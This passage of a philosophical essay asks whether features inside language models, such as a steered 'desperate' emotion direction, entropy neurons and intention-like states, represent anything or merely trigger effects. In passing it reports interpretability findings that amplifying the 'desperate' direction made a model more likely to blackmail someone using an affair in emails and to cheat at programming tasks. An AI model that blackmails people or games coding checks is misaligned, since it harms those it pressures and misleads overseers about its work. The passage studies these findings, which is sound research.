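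Someone could reply that the direction is an instruction to act as a desperate person would, which the model can carry out by threatening or by cheating. Ward allows outcomes this broad. But "what a desperate person would do" could describe almost anything the direction happens to cause. A fairer test would remove the affair from the emails and check whether the steered model finds some other desperate remedy.

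Intentions are a clearer case of directive representation. A person who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, Iwan Williams discusses whether language models have states that resemble intentions, including in their directive function and role in planning. Lindsey reports that some models can use their memory of earlier intentions to tell their own output from words a researcher has substituted for it. The case for directive content is stronger for such a state than for a confidence neuron, provided the state can produce the intended result in more than one way.

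Krakauer and Ramsey's argument about causal mediators suggests a more sceptical reply, that all of these states are only causal triggers. An engineer who knows that adding a certain direction makes blackmail more likely can predict and prevent the effect without calling the direction "desperate".

That reply works well for entropy neurons, whose effect we can explain completely by describing the rescaling. It works less well for the emotion directions. Sofroniew and colleagues derived the "desperate" direction from stories about desperate characters, and it also affected how often the model cheated at programming. The numbers in the direction alone would have given no reason to expect this, but someone who knew that it had to do with desperation might have guessed it. The label therefore helps explain the effect, which supports the view that the direction represents desperation, not that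 it is an instruction. Nobody has found a label for the massive activations that would support a similar guess.
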